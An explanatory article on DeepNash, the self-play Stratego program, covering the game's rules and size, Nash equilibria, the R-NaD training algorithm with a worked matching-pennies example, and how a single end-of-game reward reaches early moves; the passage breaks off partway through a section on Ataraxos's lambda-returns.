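# DeepNash's bluffs and sacrifices in Stratego, and what they show about delayed payoff

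## Stratego: hidden pieces and a result that comes late

DeepNash is a computer program that plays Stratego, a board game in which neither player can see what the other's pieces are. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, presented it in 2022. It learned without examples of human play, by playing billions of games against copies of itself until it could compete with expert players. DeepMind reported that it bluffed with weak pieces, hid strong ones, and gave up pieces early in a game to locate the opponent's best pieces.

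DeepNash's reported early sacrifices are of interest beyond board games because they may be evidence that a system rewarded only for the final result can learn to accept a loss now for a gain hundreds of moves later. How strong that evidence is depends on the details, starting with the rules of the game.

Stratego programs before DeepNash played at the level of a human amateur at best, according to Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced DeepNash. Even in Barrage, a short variant with eight pieces a side, hand-built programs could not beat intermediate players. The games group at Maastricht University, which was working on its own Stratego program, wrote that people often beat such bots easily and attributed this to the bluffing. DeepNash has since had a stronger and far cheaper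 successor, Ataraxos, which *Nature* published on 30 September 2026, according to Zewe (2026) in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*.

### The pieces and the rules

Stratego is a Dutch game of the 1940s, adapted from a French one, L'Attaque, that Hermance Edan patented before the First World War. The board has 10 by 10 squares. Two lakes of four squares each block part of the middle, which leaves 92 squares that pieces can stand on. Each player has 40 pieces, with the rank printed on one face only, and these are the numbers in the publisher's rule booklet, Jumbo's *Stratego Original*:

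| Rank | Piece | Number per side | Special power or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Marshal | 1 | Falls to a Spy that attacks it |
| 9 | General | 1 | |
| 8 | Colonel | 2 | |
| 7 | Major | 3 | |
| 6 | Captain | 4 | |
| 5 | Lieutenant | 4 | |
| 4 | Sergeant | 4 | |
| 3 | Miner | 5 | Removes Bombs |
| 2 | Scout | 8 | Moves any distance in a straight line |
| 1 (or S) | Spy | 1 | Captures the Marshal, but only by attacking first |
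| B | Bomb | 6 | Cannot move; destroys any attacker except a Miner |
| F | Flag | 1 | Cannot move; its capture ends the game |

Each player first arranges all 40 of their pieces, in any order, on the four rows nearest to them, with the printed faces turned away from the opponent. This arrangement is called the deployment. Red then moves first, and the players take turns.

On each turn a player moves one piece one square forwards, backwards or sideways. Moving onto a square that holds an enemy piece is an attack. Each player then reveals the piece involved, and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal. A winning attacker takes the defender's square, and a winning defender stays where it was. Players don't have to attack an adjacent enemy piece.

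The Spy is the weakest piece in the game, and any piece that attacks it removes it. But a Spy that attacks the Marshal first captures it, so even the strongest piece is always at risk from an unidentified piece next to it. Miners are low in rank and matter mostly late in the game, when the opponent's Flag turns out to sit behind Bombs that only Miners can clear. Scouts can cross the board and attack in a single turn, so players usually use them to identify distant pieces. Each side has eight Scouts, so losing one matters little.

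A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag or by leaving the opponent unable to move, usually because all their movable pieces are gone.

Competitive play adds limits on repetition, which are described in the Ataraxos paper, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). A player may not move a piece across the same boundary between two squares on more than three consecutive turns. A player who keeps threatening a fleeing piece may not recreate a position from earlier in the chase, with one narrow exception. Without such limits, a known Colonel could chase a known Major forever. Strategus, the main website for online competition, also declares a draw after 200 moves without a battle.

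### What becomes known, and when

At the start, each player knows the types of their own 40 pieces but none of the opponent's. During play, an attack reveals both pieces, and the survivor stays in play with its rank known. A piece that moves cannot be a Bomb or the Flag. A piece that moves several squares at once must be a Scout, which is why Jumbo advises players to move a Scout a single square now and then.

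These deductions follow from the rules alone, and their effect on the odds can be calculated by counting pieces. If all deployments are equally likely, a given enemy piece has a 15% chance of being a Bomb (6 of 40) before anyone moves, a 20% chance of being a Scout (8 of 40) and a 2.5% chance of being the Marshal. Once it moves, it must be one of the 33 movable pieces, so the chance that it is a Scout rises to 24% and the chance that it is the Marshal rises to 3%.

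Moving a piece one step reveals little, but leaving pieces still can eventually reveal a great deal. Suppose only seven of an opponent's pieces have never moved, and none of the Bombs has been revealed. Those seven must be the six Bombs and the Flag. A player who had also left a Sergeant unmoved on the back row would preserve some doubt about which pieces were which, but would have gone the whole game without using the Sergeant.

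Players also draw uncertain inferences about a piece's rank from how the opponent uses it. A piece that retreats from a Colonel is probably weaker than a Colonel. A piece that approaches one is probably stronger, or its owner wants it to look stronger. Bluffing depends entirely on these inferences, because the rules don't let a Bomb move or a Sergeant cross the board in one turn.

A careful player can keep a piece's identity hidden for the whole game, but once it is revealed it can't be hidden again. On a wooden board the opponent might forget which piece was the General, but online versions of the game display the pieces that have been revealed, and Perolat and colleagues gave DeepNash the same help. So a Marshal that captures a Sergeant makes a small immediate gain, but its player is at a disadvantage for the rest of the game because the opponent now knows where to send the Spy and which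 piece to keep weaker pieces away from. When making the capture, it is hard to judge how that disadvantage compares with the value of a Sergeant. The claims about DeepNash depend on decisions of this kind.

### How large and how long

The number of ways to deploy one side is a standard counting problem. Forty distinct pieces could stand on forty squares in 40! orders (40 × 39 × 38 and so on down to 1). Swapping two Scouts changes nothing, so the count has to be divided by the number of orders within each group of identical pieces:

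40! / (8! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2! × 6!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33

The divisors stand for the Scouts, the Miners, the three ranks with four pieces each, the Majors, the Colonels and the Bombs. There is only one Marshal, one General, one Spy and one Flag, so these add no factor. A computer that checked a billion deployments a second would need about 45 million billion years to check them all.

Most accounts of the game include a much bigger number, 10^66. Perolat and colleagues give it as the number of possible deployments "for each player", and Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* repeats it without saying whose deployments it counts. The arithmetic does not support "each". Squaring 1.4 × 10^33 gives 2 × 10^66, so 10^66 counts pairs of deployments, one for Red and one for Blue. A player doesn't know the opponent's half of the pair, and Sokota and colleagues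 accordingly refer to "over 10^33" configurations.

The correction doesn't make the problem any easier. In Texas hold'em poker, an opponent holds one of 1,326 possible two-card hands, and the successful poker programs rely on methods that need more computation as the number of possibilities grows. None of these methods is feasible for Stratego, where an opponent's pieces can be arranged in about 10^33 ways.

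Game length is harder to pin down because it depends on who is playing. Popular Science gives an average of more than 380 moves, against about 40 in chess. Chess players count a turn by each side as one move, so the comparable chess figure is nearer 80. DeepMind's announcement, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), lists about 1,000 turns per game but doesn't state whether people or programs played them.

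Sokota and colleagues report that Ataraxos trained for 208 billion steps over 163 million finished games. Each step is one move by one player, so the games averaged roughly 1,280 moves, more than three times the human average. For DeepNash, they give about 5.5 billion games and between 5 and 10 trillion training examples. DeepNash places its 40 pieces one at a time and picks each move in two steps, first the piece and then the square. If each placement or step is one training example, its games averaged about 400 to 900 moves, a loose estimate but also on the long side.

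It is not entirely clear why programs play such long games against themselves. Unlike people, DeepNash could not agree to a draw, and its training games stopped automatically only after 2,000 moves, or after 200 moves without an attack. Players who faced Ataraxos also noticed that it stalled and pestered them when it was behind, more persistently than a person would. The average length also covers all of training, including the early games, when both sides played badly.

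Most of these moves capture nothing. Every battle removes at least one of the 80 pieces, so a game can have at most about 80 battles. That leaves at least 1,200 moves without a capture in a game of 1,280 moves, and about 300 in a human game of 380. Those moves can only affect position and what each side reveals about its pieces.

The most quoted measure of the game's size is its game tree, which contains every possible sequence of play. Perolat and colleagues give 10^535 for Stratego, 10^360 for Go and 10^164 for no-limit Texas hold'em. Stratego has far fewer distinct legal positions, around 10^115, because many sequences lead to the same board.

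Estimates like 10^535 raise a typical number of choices per turn to the power of a typical number of turns, so they are very sensitive to the length of the game. Over 380 turns, 10^535 implies about 25 choices a turn, which is believable. Over DeepMind's 1,000 turns, it implies between three and four, which is too few for a board crowded with movable pieces. DeepMind's announcement gives both 10^535 and 1,000 turns, but the two figures probably do not describe the same kind of game. For delayed payoff, the length of the game matters more than the size of the tree, because a decision in the opening may come several hundred moves before the only result that counts.

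### Some terms from game theory and machine learning

Stratego is a game of imperfect information, meaning that at least one player knows something another does not. Chess and Go are games of perfect information, because both players can see everything. Stratego is also a zero-sum game. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, so the two players' scores always add up to zero.

DeepNash chooses its moves using a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible move in a position. This policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. DeepNash learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and training adjusts the settings to make those that led to better results more likely. It trains through self-play, meaning it plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as fast as it does.

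The same network also has a value function, which estimates the final result from the current position on the scale from −1 to +1. A value of 0 means an even game, and 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning if draws are ignored, since 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

In chess a player loses nothing in principle by always choosing the same best move in the same position, but in Stratego an opponent can exploit a predictable player by preparing the best answer in advance. Suppose the Flag can stand only in the left or the right corner, and the attacker has time to reach just one of them, a simplified game that game theorists call matching pennies. A defender who always hides the Flag on the left will lose every game to an attacker who has noticed.

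The remedy is a mixed strategy, which chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. If the defender hides the Flag in each corner half the time, the attacker finds it in half the games whatever the attacker does. If the attacker also chooses each corner half the time, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes their pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

If the defender instead hides the Flag on the left 70% of the time, an attacker who always goes left wins 70 games in 100 and loses 30, for an average result of 0.4 instead of 0. That difference of 0.4 is the defender's exploitability. A strategy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent could win against it than against an equilibrium strategy.

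An equilibrium strategy is defensive. In the announcement, Perolat and colleagues explain that a perfectly unexploitable player would win at least half of the time, and would win as little as half only against an equally perfect opponent. But such a player does not look for an opponent's weaknesses. The defender who splits evenly between corners wins no more than half of the games, even against an opponent who always attacks on the left.

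Nobody can work out Stratego's equilibrium on paper, as anyone can for the two-corner game. Nobody can measure exploitability exactly either, because that requires finding the best possible counter-strategy, which Perolat and colleagues call computationally intractable in a game of this size. Their learning algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), steers self-play toward an equilibrium without computing that counter-strategy.

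A defender who uses a mixed strategy, splitting evenly between the left and right corners, gains nothing later in the same game by doing so. In any one game against an attacker who also splits evenly, the two corners are equally good. The advantage comes across many games, because an opponent who has watched a hundred of them has learned nothing useful about the next. Bluffing works in a similar way. A Scout that chases a Colonel is convincing only if the same player would also chase Colonels with the Marshal, and each extra bluff makes the next one less believable.

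## How self-play is steered toward an equilibrium

A program that learns by playing copies of itself has no fixed target, because every change in one copy's play changes the best reply for the other. This causes little trouble in chess, where a strong move stays strong even when the opponent expects it. In games with hidden information, it can keep the program from ever settling on a strategy. R-NaD, the algorithm behind DeepNash, is meant to solve this problem.

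### Why plain self-play goes in circles

In the two-corner game, an attacker must guess where a defender has hidden the Flag. If both players start out favouring the left, the attacker keeps winning, so the defender learns to hide on the right. The attacker then learns to go right, the defender drifts back to the left, and the attacker follows. At equilibrium, both players would split their choices evenly between the corners, but they keep circling that point without settling there because each is always learning to beat what the other did recently.

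Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) that when two players in a zero-sum game use learning rules from a large family, almost every path they take returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This is called Poincaré recurrence. In *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) extended the result to games with hidden information and many turns, provided that the equilibrium gives every move some positive probability. Their proof shows that the learning process never shrinks a region of possible policies, so no equilibrium can draw nearby policies in. It also shows that the process stays bounded, and the two properties together force it to return.

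Real training takes steps of finite size, which can make matters worse. According to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025), plain self-play can cycle, diverge or behave chaotically, and it can end with a maximally exploitable policy.

In Stratego, the frequency of bluffing might cycle. If a program often chases Colonels with Scouts, its copies learn to attack the chasing piece, so bluffing stops working and becomes rare. The copies then learn to run away, and bluffing works again. Stopping training at an arbitrary moment would produce a program that bluffs far too much or far too little.

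An older remedy is to average all the past policies. Over one full two-corner cycle, each player goes left about half the time, so the average approaches the equilibrium even though no single policy does. But averaging is awkward with neural networks because it requires either storing every past version or training another network to imitate them all, which introduces errors. R-NaD is meant to make the latest policy itself converge, so no averaging is needed.

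Perolat and colleagues also contrast their approach with earlier programs for StarCraft, Dota and Capture the Flag. The developers of those programs stabilised self-play with some combination of past opponents, human games and reward shaping, which means rewarding the program for intermediate achievements. DeepNash's training used none of these. Reward shaping would have undermined any evidence about delayed payoff, because rewarding captures trains a program to make them whether or not they help it win.

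### The three steps

R-NaD changes the game slightly so that learning settles, lets it settle, and then changes the game again. It needs a reference policy, called the regularisation policy, and penalises players for departing from it.

The reward transformation adds this penalty to the ordinary payoff. If a player makes move a and the opponent makes move b, the player's new reward is

r(a, b) − η log[π(a) / π_reg(a)] + η log[π_opp(b) / π_opp,reg(b)]

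Here r is the ordinary payoff, π is the player's current policy, π_reg is its regularisation policy, η (eta) sets the strength of the penalty, and the logarithm is natural. A player loses reward for a move it makes more often than the regularisation policy would, and gains reward for a move it makes less often. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the player's reward, so the two players' rewards still sum to zero.

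Suppose the regularisation policy goes left 99.9% of the time, η is 0.2, and an attacker starts going left and right equally often. Each move to the right lowers the attacker's reward by 0.2 × log(0.5/0.001), or about 1.24, which is more than the reward for a win. Each move to the left raises it by about 0.14.

Next comes the learning itself, which follows the replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory that describes how successful types spread through a population:

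rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × [Q(a) − average Q]

Q(a) is the expected reward of move a against the opponent's current policy, and the average reward weights each move by its probability. Moves become more common when they do better than average and rarer when they do worse. If the defender hides on the left 70% of the time and the attacker goes left half the time, then without any penalty Q is 0.4 for left, −0.4 for right and 0 on average. So the attacker's probability of going left grows at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 per unit of time.

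The replicator dynamics keep cycling in the original game, but they converge to a single fixed point when the penalty is added. This fixed point is not an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty pulls it toward the regularisation policy.

The update step deals with that bias. The fixed point becomes the new regularisation policy, and the process starts again from the reward transformation.

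### Matching pennies, worked through

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with matching pennies, the game on which the two-corner example is based. They set η to 0.2 and begin with a regularisation policy under which both players choose heads with probability 0.999. In the two-corner version, heads corresponds to left, the attacker wins when the choices match, and the defender wins when they differ.

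The fixed point follows from the formulas. The replicator dynamics stop when every move that still has some probability earns the same total reward, since otherwise the better one would go on growing. The opponent's penalty does not depend on the player's own move, so it drops out, which leaves

Q(a) − η log[π(a) / π_reg(a)] = the same constant for every move

where Q now means the expected payoff in the original game. Rearranging gives

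π(a) is proportional to π_reg(a) × exp(Q(a)/η)

So the fixed point is the regularisation policy, reweighted in favour of moves that do well against the opponent's fixed point. With two moves, the odds of left against right are the odds under the regularisation policy, 999 to 1, multiplied by exp[(Q(left) − Q(right))/0.2].

If the defender hides on the left with probability 0.263, the attacker expects −0.474 from going left and +0.474 from going right. Left minus right, divided by 0.2, is about −4.74, and exp(−4.74) is about 0.0087. Multiplying by 999 gives odds of 8.7 to 1, so the attacker goes left with probability 0.897. Against that attacker, the defender's difference is about −1.59. The same calculation gives 0.00036 and then odds of 0.36 to 1, so the defender hides on the left with probability 0.263, the value we started from. The two probabilities are therefore consistent with each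 other, and they match the paper's 0.896 and 0.263 except for the last digit of the attacker's.

The attacker goes left nine times in ten even though the Flag is usually on the right. Going right would add 0.95 to its payoff, but it would also add 0.95 to its penalty, because the regularisation policy almost never went right. The attacker therefore gains nothing by changing.

After the update step the penalty counts from 0.897 instead of 0.999, and going right becomes much cheaper. Solving the same two equations again, round after round, gives these results:

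| Round | Attacker goes left | Defender hides left | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 0.897 | 0.263 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.505 | 0.00004 |

The distance in the last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, summed over both players. A single probability can overshoot, as the attacker's does in round 2, but the total distance falls every round.

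The odds formula implies that the process can end only at an even split. From one round to the next, a player's odds change by the factor exp[(Q(left) − Q(right))/η], so they stay the same only if left and right are equally good against the opponent. That is true for both players only when each goes left half the time. Perolat, Munos and colleagues also proved that the process must reach this equilibrium. In each round, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least as much as the policies have moved, so the policies cannot keep moving forever without reaching it.

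A larger η makes each round settle faster and more reliably, but it keeps the fixed point closer to the old policy, so the process needs more rounds.

### What the proof covers

The guarantee that each round settles comes from a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shrinks along every path a system can take and reaches zero only at its resting point. For R-NaD it is the divergence between the round's fixed point and the current policy:

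H(π) = sum over both players and all moves of π_fix(a) × log[π_fix(a) / π(a)]

In one-shot games like matching pennies, H shrinks at a rate of at least η times its current size. With η at 0.2, H at least halves every 3.5 units of time. The proof assumes that learning is continuous, expected payoffs are exact, and the policy is a table with a separate entry for every move.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues extended the argument to games with many turns, where the guarantee is weaker. For the kind of penalty DeepNash uses, the guaranteed rate includes an extra factor that depends on how likely the opponent's play is to reach the least likely situation in the game. In a game of several hundred moves, that factor is so small that the bound guarantees nothing within any realistic training time.

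The 2020 paper's proof that repeated rounds reach an exact equilibrium in such games covers only those in which every equilibrium gives every move a positive probability, though the paper conjectures that the result holds more widely. Stratego almost certainly fails this condition, because it has many outright blunders that Perolat and colleagues presume an exact equilibrium would never play. The theorem also uses a penalty that divides by the probability that the opponent's play reaches the position. DeepNash's penalty omits that division, which makes it easier to estimate from sampled games. So the published theorem does not strictly cover Stratego, even before a neural network is involved.

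### The version that learned Stratego

A policy for Stratego is too large to store in a table, so DeepNash uses a neural network. The network takes in the board as a stack of 82 grids, each 10 by 10 squares. A shared body processes the grids and feeds four smaller networks, called heads. One head places the pieces during deployment, one chooses which piece to move, one chooses where to move it, and the fourth is the value function. All four train together, so DeepNash learns to deploy its pieces while it learns to play from those deployments.

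The three steps stay the same, but each becomes approximate. The penalty applies at every turn of the game, with η again at 0.2. A round ends after a set number of training steps, whether or not the policy has settled. During the first half of each round, training gradually blends the old penalty into the new one. Under the published settings, early rounds last 10,000 steps each and later ones 100,000, for a little over 160 rounds in total. The settings also list a final stage with rounds of 35,000 steps, but a run of the stated length would end before reaching it.

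To improve the policy, DeepNash's training estimates how good each move was, using a version of v-trace, a method that works backwards through finished games. The policy changes a little between playing a game and learning from it, so v-trace gives less weight to moves that the current policy would make less often. A move that had a probability of 20% when it was played and has 10% now counts for half. A move that has become more likely gets no extra weight, which keeps the estimates stable. DeepMind's adaptation also corrects for the opponent's moves between a player's own turns.

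These estimates include the penalties, so the value head learns to predict the final result plus the net penalties still to come. A value of 0.4 is therefore not exactly a prediction of the final result, though the difference should be small when the policy barely changes from one round to the next.

DeepNash updates its policy through Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), a version of the replicator dynamics for neural networks. The network gives each possible move a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary policy-gradient methods also make successful moves more likely, but they scale the change in a move's score by the move's current probability. A move that has become very rare then hardly recovers, even if it is now the best one. NeuRD drops this scaling. The paper on the game library *OpenSpiel* (2019) describes the practical benefit as faster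 adaptation to a changing environment. Self-play is such an environment because the opponent is always changing. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that when the policy is a simple table, the rule matches a standard step-by-step form of the replicator dynamics.

But NeuRD's updates are noisy. The program learns only from the moves it made in training, so NeuRD has to give more weight to the evidence from rare ones. When a move with a probability of 1% is played, it counts a hundredfold. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) showed that this weighting gives NeuRD's updates a higher variance than ordinary policy-gradient updates, in which the weighting cancels out.

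Training ran for 7.21 million steps of 768 complete games each, which makes up the 5.5 billion games mentioned earlier. It used 1,024 nodes of TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, with 768 for learning and 256 for playing the games. DeepNash's corresponding author told Sokota and colleagues from memory that the run took two to three months, and they estimated its cost at $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices.

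Softmax never gives a legal move a probability of exactly zero, so the trained policy still made an absurd move now and then. Over 500 turns, a blunder with a 0.1% chance per turn has a 39% chance of happening at least once, and an opponent could shuffle pieces and wait for it. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned the network on a trimmed version of its policy, which drops every move with a probability below 3% and rounds the rest to multiples of 1/32. The finished program also applies separate hand-written corrections when it plays.

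Trimming removes blunders, but it also removes rare moves that belong in the equilibrium strategy. If the equilibrium called for some bluff 2% of the time, the trimmed policy would never make it.

### What "model-free" means, and what the reward leaves out

Perolat and colleagues call DeepNash model-free, meaning that it doesn't use the opponent's play to calculate how likely each hidden piece is to be a Marshal, a Bomb or anything else. It also trains without search, so it doesn't try out possible continuations before it moves. The successful poker programs both calculate such probabilities and search.

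The network does receive one kind of estimate about hidden pieces, the piece-counting described earlier, which is based only on the rules. The network itself would have to draw any inferences from the opponent's behaviour. It may well do so, since its input includes recent moves, but the training does not require these inferences and the output does not include them.

The reward consists only of the game's final result and the penalty for departing from the regularisation policy. DeepNash gets no separate reward for capturing a Major, keeping its General hidden or luring a Spy into the open. If it bluffs regularly, the most natural explanation is that bluffing won games against copies of itself that were learning to detect bluffs.

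The penalty complicates that explanation slightly. Training starts from a random policy, and DeepNash is penalized for departing from it throughout the first round. Each later round starts from the policy the previous round produced. A single game cannot show whether an odd-looking move with a probability of 10% belongs to the equilibrium mix or is a remnant of an earlier policy that training never fully removed.

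### Whether DeepNash reached an equilibrium

The DeepNash paper claims that the trained program converges to an approximate, or ε-Nash, equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. Its conclusion describes this convergence as demonstrated empirically. The strength of this claim depends on the size of ε, which the paper does not give. Results in Stratego range from −1 to +1, so any two strategies, however bad, form an ε-equilibrium if ε is 2.

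The empirical evidence consists of DeepNash's wins against people and other programs, which don't measure how close its strategy is to an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock will come out ahead against a crowd that favours scissors but lose every game to an opponent who always plays paper. None of DeepNash's opponents was trained specifically to beat it.

Even when exploitability is too hard to compute exactly, researchers can test for it by freezing a program and training a new one solely to beat it. Whatever the new program wins is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better challenger might win more. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *NashPG* for Battleship and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, but DeepMind published no such test for DeepNash. Running one may no longer be possible, since DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that the program's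 code no longer works.

Yu and colleagues also state that R-NaD's guarantee applies to an idealised setting in which every round is solved exactly, and that it does not transfer directly to the version that uses NeuRD and a neural network.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect DeepMind's training method to move toward an equilibrium, and the resulting program played well, but how close it came to an equilibrium is unknown. Some press coverage overstated this result. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) attributed DeepNash's success to finding a Nash equilibrium, with tactics that an opponent cannot exploit, but no one has solved Stratego in that sense.

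### R-NaD against simpler methods

In much smaller games, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. Perolat, Munos and colleagues ran the first tests on four such games, the largest of which had 24,576 distinct situations a player could face. In Leduc poker, a toy version with 936 such situations, two players using the team's best policy could still gain a combined 0.10 by switching to perfect counter-strategies, compared with 0.12 for the best earlier method the team cites. But that policy came from a variant that simply weakened the penalty over time. DeepNash inherited a different variant, which replaces the regularisation policy. Its advantage was that it still converged when the penalty was very strong, so it was less sensitive to the choice of η.

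Rudolph and colleagues ran a far larger comparison in 2025. They wrote fast programs to calculate exploitability in five games with millions of situations each: a small version of Liar's Dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. They trained seven algorithms on each game, trying 50 combinations of settings per algorithm and then rerunning the best five with new random seeds, for about 7,000 training runs in all.

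Three of the seven algorithms were general-purpose policy-gradient methods. They included PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, and magnetic mirror descent, which also keeps the policy close to a reference policy. These three methods did best overall, although many researchers had assumed that such methods were unsound in games with hidden information. R-NaD matched them in a few cases and usually did worse.

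This evidence has limits, partly because four of the five games resemble one another. Each run lasted 10 million steps, while DeepNash learned from trillions of training examples. R-NaD might need the longer run, or settings outside the range the researchers tried. Several of the researchers, including Sokota, later built Ataraxos with a method from the winning family. The researchers acknowledged that readers should examine their tuning of rival methods closely, and they published their code and the results of every run.

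Yu and colleagues later found much the same pattern in separate experiments, where R-NaD often did as well as the other methods early in training but then stopped improving. They suspected its update rule, NeuRD, so they replaced it with PPO and kept the penalty and the changing regularisation policy. This version sometimes did worse in the smallest games, but in larger ones it closed much of the gap to their own algorithm, NashPG, which also replaces its reference policy in rounds. R-NaD's weakness in larger games therefore seems to be its update rule, while the idea of solving a series of penalised games holds up well. However, none of their games is as long as Stratego, and they were also comparing R-NaD with a method of their own.

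R-NaD still has a theoretical advantage. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to reach only a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better moves but still make some worse ones. With a fixed penalty, such a policy always remains somewhat exploitable. For the simpler methods, *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can approach a penalised equilibrium in these games. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

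Simpler methods have since succeeded in large games too. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information and long-term planning. The program was trained by plain policy-gradient self-play, with rewards only for wins and losses, in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Ataraxos damps the cycling by matching the strength of its penalty to the size of its updates, and it learned Stratego from about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash. Strong play in a long game with hidden pieces evidently does not require R-NaD.

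## How the final result reaches early moves, and what the program remembers

Suppose DeepNash gives up a Major on its thirtieth move, learns where the opponent's Marshal is, and captures the Flag 600 moves later. It gets its only reward, a +1, when it captures the Flag. Training has to make the early sacrifice more likely from that reward alone, although both players made hundreds of other moves in between and most of them had nothing to do with the sacrifice. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. DeepNash and Ataraxos handle it in nearly opposite ways.

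### Working back from the end of the game

DeepNash learns only from whole games, each stored in training as a sequence of up to 3,600 steps. Each player's deployment takes 40 steps and each move takes two, which leaves room for 1,760 moves, a little under the 2,000-move limit on training games. Few games are likely to have come near either limit.

Training then works back from the last step to the first placement, computing the return at each step. The return is the total reward from that step to the end of the game. Leaving aside R-NaD's penalties, which add smaller amounts along the way, the reward is zero at every step except the last, so every decision the winner made has a return of +1, including where it put its first piece.

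Perolat and colleagues describe these returns as exact and computed "without any bootstrapping". Bootstrapping means training the estimate for one position on the network's own estimates for later positions, and many programs do it so that they don't have to wait for the result. DeepNash's claim to avoid it may seem odd, because v-trace, the method it adapts, has value estimates all through its formula. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, introduced v-trace and showed why those estimates usually drop out. The calculation begins with the estimate for the current position and adds a correction for every later step, equal to the new estimate minus the old one. Suppose the estimates for three successive positions are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, and the player then wins. The corrections are −0.3, +0.5 and +0.7, and

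0.1 − 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 1

The estimates in the middle cancel, however wrong they are, and the final result is all that remains.

The network's own estimates cancel completely only if the policy has not changed since it played the game. When a later move has become less likely, v-trace shrinks the corrections that follow it, and these reductions multiply over a long game. If v-trace multiplied a correction at the end by 0.99 for each of 200 later steps, only about 13% of it would reach the early move, and the network's estimates would supply the rest. How much this mattered depends on how much the policy changed between playing a game and learning from it.

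DeepNash's definition of value also has no discount factor. The original v-trace has one, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, a win 1,000 steps away would count for about 0.00004 of an immediate one, so it would have almost no influence on opening moves. Without a discount, a win counts in full at any distance, so DeepNash's reward gives it no reason to win sooner.

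### Right on average, but very noisy

The great advantage of the full return is that it doesn't depend on the network's own value estimates, so it has low bias. If early sacrifices of a certain kind win more games, their returns will be higher on average, even if the value function gives low estimates for all of them.

Judging an early move by the final result gives a noisy estimate of its worth. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the others, so the noise tends to grow with the length of the task. They consider bias the worse problem, because more samples can compensate for noise, but a biased estimate can lead training to a poor policy however much data it gets.

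A small benefit from one move in Stratego might take thousands of games to detect. Suppose sacrificing the Major raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, which raises the expected result from 0 to 0.02. A single game returns +1 or −1, so its standard deviation is about 1, fifty times the effect. The standard error of the average over n games is that standard deviation divided by the square root of n. A DeepNash training batch contains 768 games, and even if the sacrifice occurred in every one, the standard error would be 0.036, still larger than the effect. Reducing it to 0.01, half the effect, would take about 10,000 games with the sacrifice.

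DeepNash trained on 5.5 billion games. One of its later training rounds, at 100,000 batches, contains about 77 million. If a sacrifice of this kind turns up in one game in a thousand, a single round has 77,000 examples, and the standard error of their average result is below 0.004, which is small enough to detect the effect. But hardly any two games begin from the same pair of deployments, so an exact mid-game position is unlikely to recur, and the examples would almost all come from different positions. Averaging over them works only to the extent that the network treats those positions as similar, and it has to do so while the policy keeps changing.

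*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) identifies another source of noise in games with hidden information. In most single-player tasks, a program chooses at random mainly to explore, and the randomness fades as it learns, but in a game like Stratego the randomness is part of good play and never goes away. The paper illustrates this with matching pennies, and the two-corner version works the same way. If a defender hides the Flag on the left and the attacker picks each side half the time, the defender's choice is worth exactly 0, yet every game records either +1 or −1, depending on which side the attacker picked. Even a perfect value function doesn't remove this noise from the return, and a game of Stratego contains many such choices after any early move.

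### Ataraxos and the chain of short estimates

Ataraxos learns its moves from λ-returns (lambda-returns), which blend the network's estimates for later positions:

λ-return = (1 − λ) × (V₁ + λV₂ + λ²V₃ + …)

Here V₁ is the estimated result at the same player's next turn, V₂ is the estimate one turn after that, and so on. If the game ends, the remaining weight goes to the real result. Setting λ to 1 gives the full return, as in DeepNash, and setting it to 0 gives only V₁.

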